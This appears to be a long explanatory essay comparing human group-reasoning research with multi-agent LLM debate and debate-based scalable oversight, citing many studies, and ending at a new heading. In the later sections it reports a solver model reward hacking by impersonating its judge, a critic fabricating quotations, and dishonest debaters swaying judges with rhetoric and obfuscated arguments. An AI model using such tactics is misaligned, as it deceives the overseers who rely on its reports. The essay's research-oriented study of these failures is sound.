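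Groups may do better because they are more likely to include someone who knows the answer. If 9% of people know it, 38–43% of groups that size would include such a person, so many of the successful groups would have had to work it out together. But the 9% figure rests on only three people out of 32, and *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) gives the usual rate as 10–20%. At 20%, 67–74% of groups would include someone who knew, which is almost enough to explain the result if that person always convinced the rest.

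### Why the right answer tends to win

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have a theory of why that would happen. They argue that reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments with others rather than for solitary thought. People look for reasons to support what they already believe and settle for the first one that seems good enough. In conversation this saves effort, because an unconvinced listener will point out what is wrong. But people judge other people's arguments more strictly, since they would otherwise be easy to mislead. If the theory is right, people should often reason badly alone and well with someone who disagrees.

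In 2016, Mercier and several colleagues tested whether people are lazy about checking their own arguments. They showed participants their own arguments but presented them as somebody else's. More than half of those who didn't recognize their argument rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong.

A group could also reach the right answer by following its most confident member, if people who are right tend to be more confident. To rule this out, Trouche and colleagues gave 42 students in Paris three trick questions, including this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so how much is the ball? Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. After answering, each student read one printed argument from an earlier participant, with no sign of how confident that person had been. In 40 cases, a student with a wrong answer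 read an argument for the right one, and 18 of them switched to it. In 35 cases, a student with the right answer read an argument for a wrong one, and nobody switched.

A larger experiment used a question about three people. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people think it is impossible to tell.

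Of the 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 39% switched after reading an argument for the right one, while none of the 19 who had solved the problem switched. The more confident half of the people who were wrong switched about as often as the less confident half (42% and 36%). Persuasive wording alone did not explain the switches. When the researchers changed the question so that the same argument no longer worked, it misled only one of 26 people.

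Finally, they had Swiss students discuss the question in groups of three to five. Working alone, 22% had solved it, and after the discussion 63% answered correctly. Of the 12 groups that included someone who had solved it, 11 adopted that person's answer, although in four of those 11 somebody else was the most confident. The twelfth rejected the correct answer on the ground that widowers, for instance, might be neither married nor unmarried. Three more groups found the answer although no member had solved it alone.

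The argument about Linda is in effect a very short proof. A listener can check each step, so it doesn't matter who presents it or how sure they sound.

### When discussion misleads people

Trouche and colleagues deliberately chose problems that favor good arguments, but many questions have no answer that one person can demonstrate to another. Somebody who remembers that a bridge opened in 1937 can't prove it to a colleague who thinks it was 1932, and can only say how sure they are. For general-knowledge questions like this, researchers can reproduce a group's answer by weighting each member's answer by that member's confidence. Discussion then helps only to the extent that more confident members are more accurate.

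Groups sometimes adopt a confident member's wrong answer even when the right one can be demonstrated. In a 1997 experiment that Trouche and colleagues describe, pairs of people solved easy math problems. Of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong, seven adopted the wrong answer. Trouche and colleagues found a similar result with ten-year-olds. On two of their three problems, 14 of the 15 groups that included a child with the right answer adopted it. On the third, about a stamp collector's profit, only eight of 13 did, and confident children with the wrong answer often prevailed.

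People may also keep quiet about what they know. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants said which of three lines matched a fourth in length, after several confederates posing as participants had named the same wrong line. Participants gave the confederates' answer about a third of the time, though the right one was obvious. They conformed much less often when even one other person gave the right answer.

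Discussion among people who already agree tends to make their views more extreme, an effect psychologists call group polarization. In 2005, residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs met in separate groups to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions, and the two cities' participants ended up further apart in their views. Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts this, because everyone supplies reasons for the shared view and nobody has a motive to attack them.

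### Multi-agent debate

In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues proposed that language models could discuss questions too, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. The agents in a multi-agent debate are usually copies of one model, which can give different answers because a model picks its tokens partly at random. The procedure is:

1. Each agent answers the question on its own.
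2. Each agent receives the question again, together with the answers and reasoning from the previous round, and writes a new answer.
3. The agents repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A program returns the most common final answer.

Despite the name, no agent has to defend a position, unlike in debates before a judge.

A fair test compares the result of the discussion with a majority vote among the same number of answers from the same model. Comparing it with a single answer credits the discussion with whatever the vote in step 4 contributes. If five copies are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time without any discussion. Even the fair test favors debate, because agents in a debate also use extra computation to read one another's answers and write new ones.

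Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made this comparison with five copies of each of two small open models. Their seven sets of questions ranged from arithmetic to medicine, and average accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Two rounds of discussion, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of discussion, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |
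| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting did best for both models, and long discussions did worse than short ones. For Qwen, voting's lead came entirely from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the two-round discussion 76%. On the other six sets, both methods were right about 73% of the time. Without arithmetic, Llama's vote was still ahead by more than two points.

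### Why discussion may leave beliefs unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model in which each agent has units of belief in each possible answer. The agent gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the units. In every round, it reads all the answers, including its own previous one, and adds one unit to an answer each time that answer appears.

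Suppose that five copies each start with 6 units for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers they read will be right. A copy's expected belief in the right answer after one round is therefore

(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 9/15 = 60%

Five right answers would raise the belief to 11/15, or 73%, and a single right answer would lower it to 7/15, or 47%. The possible gains and losses, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current value.

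In this example, the majority vote is right slightly less often after the discussion (67.5% of the time) than before it (68.3%), because copies that have all read the same answers are more likely to make the same mistake.

The proof assumes that each agent listens to others who, on average, believe in the right answer as strongly as it does. This is true of identical copies that all read one another's answers. The more important assumption is that agents only count answers, so a wrong answer with no explanation has as much influence as a right one with a clear demonstration. The Paris students, by contrast, were often persuaded by good arguments and never by bad ones.

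The theorem therefore shows only that discussion is useless on average for agents that treat all answers alike. Whether real models do this has to be tested. In Choi's tests, the copies' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts for such agents.

Discussion can help if right answers have more influence than wrong ones. To see how much there was to gain, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to freeze a copy's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 83%, up from 71%. Because there is no answer key in practice, the researchers also tested two versions that used the majority's answer instead. In one, a copy kept its answer if it matched the majority's. In the other, it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both raised Qwen's accuracy in two-round discussions from about 73% to 76%, just short of the 77%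 it got from voting without discussion.

### Confidence and variety

People take account of how sure a speaker sounds, which is useful if confident people are more often right. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that the same is true of agents in Choi's model. If agents in the example above express more confidence in right answers, so that a right answer adds 1.2 units and a wrong one 0.8, the expected belief after one round is about 63% instead of 60%.

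Models tend to be confident even when they are wrong, so the researchers trained two small models to state their confidence accurately on a scale from 0 to 10 and to use the confidence that other copies stated. They also made the opening answers more varied by generating ten and starting the discussion with the five that differed most. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of questions with at least one right opening answer from 79% to 91%.

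With both changes, discussion beat a vote among five ordinary answers in all 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.1 percentage points. Plain discussion had lost to the vote in most of them. But the vote used neither the extra training nor the extra answers, so the comparison is no longer quite fair. A vote among ten answers from the trained model would have been a better test. Variety alone, which requires no training, did worse than the vote in several cases.

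*Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead encouraged disagreement during the discussion. After each round, another copy of the model picked out the answers that differed most from one another and from the majority. The agents read only those answers, along with the result of the last vote and an estimate of how uncertain each answer was. For all four small models tested, average accuracy was 1.1 to 5.9 points higher than with voting.

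In the same experiments, plain discussion beat voting on average for two of the four models. One was Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 68.9% with discussion and 68.5% with voting, although voting had been three points ahead for that model in Choi's tests. The choice of questions and prompts evidently matters about as much as the choice between discussion and voting.

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, gave every method the same limit of 960 generated tokens per question. Their debates had two agents and a moderator. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, debate was the best method for Llama (43.7%, against 40.3% for a vote among three answers) and the worst for Ministral 3 8B (47.0% against 49.0%). On grade-school math, Llama scored 83.3% with a vote and 60.7% with a debate.

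When Llama's three answers to a multi-passage question were all different, debate did fairly clearly better than voting, reaching the right answer 35% of the time compared with 16%. When at least two answers agreed, debate did slightly more harm than good. A system could therefore vote first and hold a debate only if there is no majority. Hu and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by one or two points, too little to rule out chance. This method skips debate when all the copies agree on a wrong answer, and such cases made up about a third of the questions on which debate corrected Llama's vote.

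### A discussion or just a second try?

An agent in a debate reads the other agents' answers and also gets to rethink its own. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated the effects of the two. Ten copies of a model solved grade-school math problems altered to have large, unusual numbers, then had two more rounds to revise their answers before a vote. In the debate, each copy read the other nine's answers. In a second version, each copy saw only its own answer. In a third, each copy read reasoning about unrelated problems, which the researchers call noise.

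| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 25.6% | 19.7% | 24.7% |
| Debate | 58.8% | 39.3% | 20.7% |
| Revising alone | 61.0% | 41.0% | 48.3% |
| Revising after noise | 63.2% | 40.3% | 31.3% |

Qwen's accuracy more than doubled with debate (first two rows), but revising alone did slightly better with less than a third of the tokens, and reading about unrelated problems did better still. The instructions asked for a first answer of no more than four lines, so the later rounds may have helped mainly by giving the copies more room to work. The text about unrelated problems may also have contained useful examples of arithmetic, so it may not have been a pure placebo.

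Ministral scored 28 points lower when its copies debated than when it revised alone, a difference larger than the margin of error. Debating also scored lower than a single answer, but that difference is within the margin of error. In 100 cases, Ministral solved a problem by revising alone and failed it by debating. At least one copy had started the debate with the right answer in 96 of those cases. In 56, a majority had, so an immediate vote would have been correct.

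Some of this loss may come from the limit on reply length. The researchers cut off replies to the math problems after 350 tokens, and Ministral wrote longer replies when it had more to read. On a separate multiple-choice test, the same limit had made 82% of Ministral's replies unusable, so the researchers raised it to 1,024 tokens for that test. Ministral then scored 62.0% with debate and 65.3% by revising alone, a much smaller loss.

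### When some of the agents are misinformed

The agents in these tests all started with the same information. In practice, agents may search separately, and one may find a false document. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied groups of three agents in which none tried to deceive the others, but one or more had read a false passage. They used larger open models than most studies, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B, and asked about common sense, ethics and facts. For comparison, they held a vote among three agents that answered separately, with the same number misinformed.

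With one misinformed agent, discussion was never significantly better than the vote. On the ethics questions it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others, who would have outvoted it. With two or three misinformed agents, discussion was often better than the vote, by up to 24 points, but it recovered only some of the points lost to the false passage. Groups in which all three agents had read the passage still scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not.

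A mistaken partner in the memory experiments could plant false memories, and here too one agent's error spread to others. The misinformed agent was no more persuasive than any other agent that disagreed, but it disagreed more often. The others adopted its answer in 24–62% of cases when it spoke last in each round, but in at most 17% when it spoke first.

True information spread more easily than false information on some questions. On the common-sense questions, giving one agent a helpful true passage produced 48–81% of the gain from giving it to all three, whereas giving one agent a false passage caused only 25–28% of the loss from giving it to all three. This is some evidence that these models, unlike the agents in Choi's theorem, weigh what they read and don't merely count answers.

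Becker and colleagues also found that a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points under voting when all three agents were misinformed. The warning did no significant harm when the passage was true. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote did not help, perhaps because the other agents had already stated their solutions.

For these debates, the researchers kept only false passages that two AI judges agreed were likely to mislead, so an ordinary bad document would probably do less harm.

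### Mixed teams and stronger models

Models from different companies should disagree more than copies of one model do, although they still share many errors. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three such models discussed 1,754 questions for two rounds. The final vote was two against one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of those, about a quarter. If someone could have picked out those 175 cases and used the lone model's answer, accuracy would have risen from 74.3% to 84.3%.

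The count includes only split votes, so it leaves out the cases where a model with the right answer persuaded all the others. This means it can't show that such a model usually fails to persuade them. Still, in the Swiss groups a member who had solved the problem always prevailed, while here 175 right answers remained after two rounds of discussion but did not win.

Asking another language model to read the debate and overrule the majority when necessary did more harm than good. He and colleagues had more success with a small statistical program that used signs such as whether the lone model kept to its position and introduced new arguments. When the program overturned a majority, it replaced a wrong answer with a right one about four times as often as the reverse. The real advantage may be smaller, because the researchers used the same questions to set how readily the program intervened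 and to score it.

Most of the evidence on debate comes from models with about eight billion weights, which are much weaker than the best current ones. Larger models don't necessarily conform less. In a preliminary test by Bertalanič and Fortuna, copies of a model with 32 billion weights settled on the group's most common answer 95% of the time, more often than any of the smaller models. Conforming is harmless when the most common answer is right. The test with truss problems showed that the best models are much harder to talk out of a correct answer, so they should lose fewer right answers in a discussion, but this doesn't show that they would do better than a vote.

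### Why the human result doesn't simply carry over

A group discussion leads to the right answer only if someone has that answer and can show why it is right, and the others can tell a good argument from a bad one. Copies of one model often fall short on all three conditions.

People in a group have learned different things. If one person in five can solve a puzzle, a group of five will usually include someone who can. Copies of a model have identical weights and differ only in which tokens are sampled. If a model gets a hard question right in 2% of its attempts, five copies will include a right answer only about 10% of the time. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, five copies of Qwen gave on average only 1.45 different answers to a question, so there was often no disagreement to discuss.

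A copy that has the right answer may have reached it by luck. Trouche and colleagues expected people who had guessed correctly to be unable to convince anyone, and counted an answer as right only if the person could justify it. Similarly, a model that usually gets a question wrong but occasionally gets it right may be unable to defend the right answer against four copies that have all made the same plausible mistake.

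As for the listeners, the experiments allow a rough comparison of how often they changed their minds in each direction. The figures for models come from the math debates of Bertalanič and Fortuna:

| | Wrong answers changed to right | Right answers changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students in Paris | 45% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 10.7% | 70.0% |

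The students each read one argument against their answer, while the models read nine replies, some of which agreed with them. The models might also have changed some answers without reading any replies. The problems differed too, and the length limit probably inflated Ministral's 70%. But these differences don't easily explain why none of the students gave up a right answer, while every model gave up some. Someone who has understood why the ball costs 5 cents can see what is wrong with the argument for 10.

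## Debate between two AI systems before a judge

In a judged debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a less informed judge, either a person or a weaker model, chooses between them. This differs from the discussions among models, in which no model had to defend a position and a wrong majority could outvote a model that was right.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Developers often train a model by having people rate its answers. If the raters can't tell a good answer from one that merely looks good, the model learns to produce answers that look good. In a debate, each model is rewarded for winning, so it has a reason to point out the other's errors. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a model does best by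 telling the truth, but the paper left the claim to be tested by experiment.

"AI safety via debate" also predicts that debates will be short. In one of its examples, one model recommends Alaska for a vacation and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Neither lists everything about the two places, because a debater who changes the subject concedes the point.

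### How a dispute narrows to one fact

Suppose a museum wants to know how many visitors it had last year. It has 365 daily attendance sheets, but the judge has time to read only one. Two models have read them all. Model A gives a total of 212,400 visitors, and Model B gives the correct total, 209,400.

1. A divides its total into 100,000 visitors from January to June and 112,400 from July to December.
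2. B accepts the first figure but says the second should be 109,400.
3. A divides the disputed figure into 60,000 for July to September and 52,400 for October to December. B disputes only the last number, which it puts at 49,400.
4. They keep halving the period until they disagree about a single day. A says that 3,400 people came on October 12, and B says 400.
5. The judge reads the sheet for October 12, which says 400, and B wins.

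A can put its 3,000 imaginary visitors anywhere in the year, but it can't get rid of them, because if a total is wrong, at least one of its halves must be wrong too. Nine halvings are enough to narrow 365 days down to one, and the judge only has to add a few numbers and read one sheet.

Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers. They prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them would take far too long. They present the theorem as an analogy, since people are not algorithms and models don't play perfectly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) concludes that inspecting very little of a debate can be enough for the judge, even on complex tasks.

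B won because it knew which half of the year was wrong and because the judge could trust the attendance sheet. Irving and colleagues make the second condition explicit when they say that debating whether a coin landed heads is pointless if nobody ever reveals the coin. In their small experiment, the debaters could reveal only genuine pixels from an image of a handwritten digit. The judge, a simple image classifier, identified 59.4% of the digits from six pixels without a debate and 88.9% with one.

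### Debates about a text the judge can't read

To test debate in ordinary language, researchers have mostly used questions about science-fiction stories, because judges are unlikely to know the answers already.

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words and asked them to choose between two answers to a question about it. Sometimes the workers also saw short quotations that professional writers had picked to support each answer, and sometimes they saw the writers' arguments as well. The quotations made the workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

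The arguments for the two answers did not respond to each other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments. Judges who had limited time with the story and saw only the quotations were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

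Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, changed several things at once. Their judges could not see the story at all, but could question the debaters and continue the debate for as many rounds as they liked. The debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debate team. They could show the judge short excerpts from the story, which the software marked as genuine.

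For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser who had read the story, a setup researchers call consultancy. The adviser had to argue for the right answer half of the time and the wrong one otherwise, and the judge did not know which. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to an adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, the figures were 78% and 80%, not a significant difference. GPT-4 offered much less new evidence than people did and was worse at answering its opponent. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it was an adviser arguing for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

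Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used GPT-4 Turbo, generated 16 versions of each argument, and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. Again the judges could not see the story, and a program checked each quotation against it.

| Debaters or advisers | Judges | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
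|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | near 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | near 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made them less accurate. This supports the original proposal, since training a model to win debates would make it more persuasive. But the single adviser is a weak baseline, because the experiment forces it to give the wrong answer half of the time, while a real assistant usually tries to give the right one.

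### What the quotations contribute

A judge who knows nothing about a story gains outside evidence by reading genuine excerpts from it, and much of the improvement over judging without help must come from this evidence. Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where debaters can supply verified evidence, because otherwise a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. When Parrish and colleagues separated quotations from arguments in their first experiment, only the quotations helped.

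Having an opponent still seems to matter, because an opponent affects which evidence the judge sees. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human advisers showed judges 5.8% of the story on average, while debaters showed 3.5%. Yet the judges who talked to advisers made more mistakes. In 52% of those mistakes, the judge had failed to get a dishonest adviser to reveal a crucial passage, which an opponent would have had a strong reason to quote.

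Debaters often missed useful passages too. In 46% of the judges' mistakes after human debates, the honest debater had not presented important evidence from the story. Judges also made mistakes because they were inattentive or stopped too early. In a quarter of the mistakes, they decided after one round, before either side could answer the other.

### When the judge has the same information

If quotations account for most of the gain, debate should help less when the judge has the same information as the debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nine sets of questions. For three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. For the other six, which included math, logic and questions about images, everyone had the same information. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and advisers, and the judges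 were four models, three of them weaker than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Judges did better with debate than with the single adviser on every type of task. But debate was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the task relied on an article the judge couldn't see, and even then it didn't help the weakest judge. All the judges did better still when they could read the article themselves.

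When the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, the results on text questions depended on which model was judging. GPT-3.5 gained a little from debates, while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when judging debates between copies of itself than when answering alone. The copies had no more knowledge or skill than the judge, so their arguments could do little to improve its answers.

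In another comparison, the models could choose which answer to defend. Judges believed a single adviser about as readily when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When a second model argued the other side, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also a few more of the right ones. Debate could therefore be a safer basis for training even if it doesn't raise accuracy overall, because the judge would reward fewer of the model's mistakes.

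### A critic that knows more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked for conditions under which debate works when no information is hidden from the judge. One copy of a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its solution. Another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison had no critic. The scores, out of 100, give equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions.

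| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked solutions less often when there was a critic, and treated its objections as opinions to summarize. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge, and the judge tested what it said. For example, a critic could name an input on which a program would fail. Checking that claim is much like using the attendance sheet for October 12, except that the judge can work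 out the answer instead of looking it up.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the successful pairs also included the most capable models. But the explanation fits Gemini 1.5 Pro's earlier failure to learn from copies of itself. Letting the solver and critic answer each other made no measurable difference, so the benefit came from one independent criticism.

### Facts that nobody can look up during the debate

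A judge can check a program or puzzle using only what it contains, but many factual questions require outside information. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. The debaters had no hidden document or verified quotations and relied only on a stronger model's knowledge and skill. Each had three turns of up to 100 words.

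The judges answered before and after reading a debate. The researchers recruited people so that about half of them began with a false belief about the general topic. The models in this table had no such belief built into their instructions:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
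| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the improvements for people and GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma were statistically significant. A single adviser did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The result for people is encouraging but weaker than it looks. They were right less than half the time before the debate, so a debate that only left them guessing would have produced about half of the improvement. The percentages imply about 92 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. People also gained the most partly because they had the most room to improve, since most of the models already answered most of the questions correctly.

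In the hidden-story experiment by Khan and colleagues, debate raised people's accuracy by 28 points, from 60% to 88%. Here, accuracy rose by 16 points, and final accuracy was far lower. The questions and debaters differed, but we would expect these results if verified quotations produced much of the gain in the hidden-story experiment.

Combining judges' answers helped more than having the judges discuss the debate. When Carro and colleagues put the human judges into groups and gave confident votes more weight, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate condition, judges read a debate and then discussed it with one another. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion.

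*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) covers COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which people have stronger opinions. GPT-4o judged more accurately with a single adviser that was right, but much less accurately with one that was confidently wrong. Debates gave steadier results, especially with a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B. But the debaters' speaking order and ability still affected the verdict.

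### Persuasive lies

Irving's central claim would be easier to believe if truth were more persuasive than falsehood even without a debate. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which models tried to change people's minds in conversation. When people were unsure, true and false claims persuaded them equally well. False claims did relatively worse only with people who were already confident of the truth. An honest debater therefore can't count on the truth to sound more convincing to a judge who doesn't know the answer. The experiments don't show what would happen in a debate, though, because nobody argued the other side.

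A liar in a debate can also use rhetoric to sway the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), two models argued over who had committed the crime in a detective story. The models had read the story, but the 369 human judges had not. In some debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to include a trick, such as jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy, or heavy emphasis on information the judge had already heard. On average, this shifted the verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used the trick, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

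The average effect is fairly secure, though the study was too small to establish an effect for any one trick. The average probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. Also, only one side used tricks in the study, whereas both sides would learn them in training, and the effects might partly cancel out.

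Michael and colleagues compare debate with trials in countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, where each side's lawyer tries to win by any means the rules allow. Critics say that this rewards the more skillful or better-funded side, and that lawyers hold back evidence to surprise their opponents. Using the same model for both sides of an AI debate removes the difference in skill. In an inquisitorial system, a neutral magistrate gathers the evidence instead. But replacing the debaters with an AI magistrate would not solve the original problem, because developers would first have to train the magistrate to seek the truth.

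Debate may also suit some questions better than others. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving equations with choosing a restaurant or an immigration policy, where a debater may be able to win with a compelling lie by using misleading arguments.

### Training models by debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but the experiments so far used models that had not been trained to debate. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that in one early attempt with the science-fiction stories, training models to debate copies of themselves raised judges' accuracy by about 4%.

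In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate training with a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style math problems. In ordinary training, a weaker model judged each solution, and the solver earned a reward if the judge accepted it. The solver soon learned to fool the judge instead of solving the problems, which researchers call reward hacking. By the time training was 60% complete, almost all of its solutions included comments in which it pretended to be the judge or a critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell.

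In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level as training continued. Training with the answer key instead of a judge reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

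But the critic learned to cheat as well. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. They think critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic regularly made up quotations from the solution and easily swayed the judge, even though the judge could see the solution. A program like the one that checked quotations against the science-fiction stories would have caught the false quotations.

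Math may also be an unusually favorable subject, because a judge can often check a step by working through it. The researchers have not yet shown that the method works on questions without a clear right answer.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Model B won the museum debate because it had the daily figures and could identify which half of the year was wrong. Suppose instead that Model A gives an argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and that neither model can find the bad step in a reasonable amount of time. B may be confident that the conclusion is false, but it has to choose a step for the judge to examine. If it picks one at random, there is a 99% chance that the judge will find nothing wrong and A will win.

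Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Michael and colleagues recount that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into the problem when people debated tricky physics questions. The judge can't simply reject long arguments, since some true conclusions need them and a sound long argument can look like an obfuscated one. This directly challenges the claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell, because here the liar has the easier job.

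In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing what B has to do. A, now the prover, still breaks its claim into steps. But B, the estimator, gives the probability that each step is right instead of having to find the wrong one. In the example, B can say 99% for every step. A can't take advantage of these estimates, because it doesn't know where the flaw is either. And 100 steps that are each 99% likely to be right make a weak argument. If the doubts are independent, the chance that every step is right is

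0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%. B has cast serious doubt on the conclusion without finding the mistake.

The same small doubts could also defeat an honest argument for a true claim, so the theorem needs a further assumption, called stability. Roughly, a true claim must have an argument whose conclusion does not change when the estimates for its steps are slightly off. A conclusion with several separate lines of support may meet this condition, while a long chain in which every step is essential may not. When a claim meets the condition, the theorem implies that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent.

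Such guarantees also depend on how well the models debate and how well the judge decides. Kenton and colleagues note that the theory covers only debaters that have finished learning the best strategy from the judge's decisions. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which systematic errors by the judge let dishonest debaters win. Theorists are still working on the rules, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes another protocol.

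It is unclear how often models would use obfuscated arguments in practice. Michael and colleagues did not find them a significant problem in debates about short stories, where the judge could usually decide from a few quotations. Obfuscated arguments would be more likely in debates about long calculations or large bodies of research, but few experiments have tried such debates.

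## Shared errors and accountability among checkers

A second checker is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Debate, for example, helped most when the critic knew something the judge didn't. Giving a model the role of critic or reviewer doesn't ensure that its mistakes will be different. Human institutions look for checkers with different knowledge, and they can also penalize those who do the job badly. A developer who copies a procedure such as peer review doesn't automatically get checkers with different knowledge or a way to penalize bad checking.

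### How often models make the same mistake

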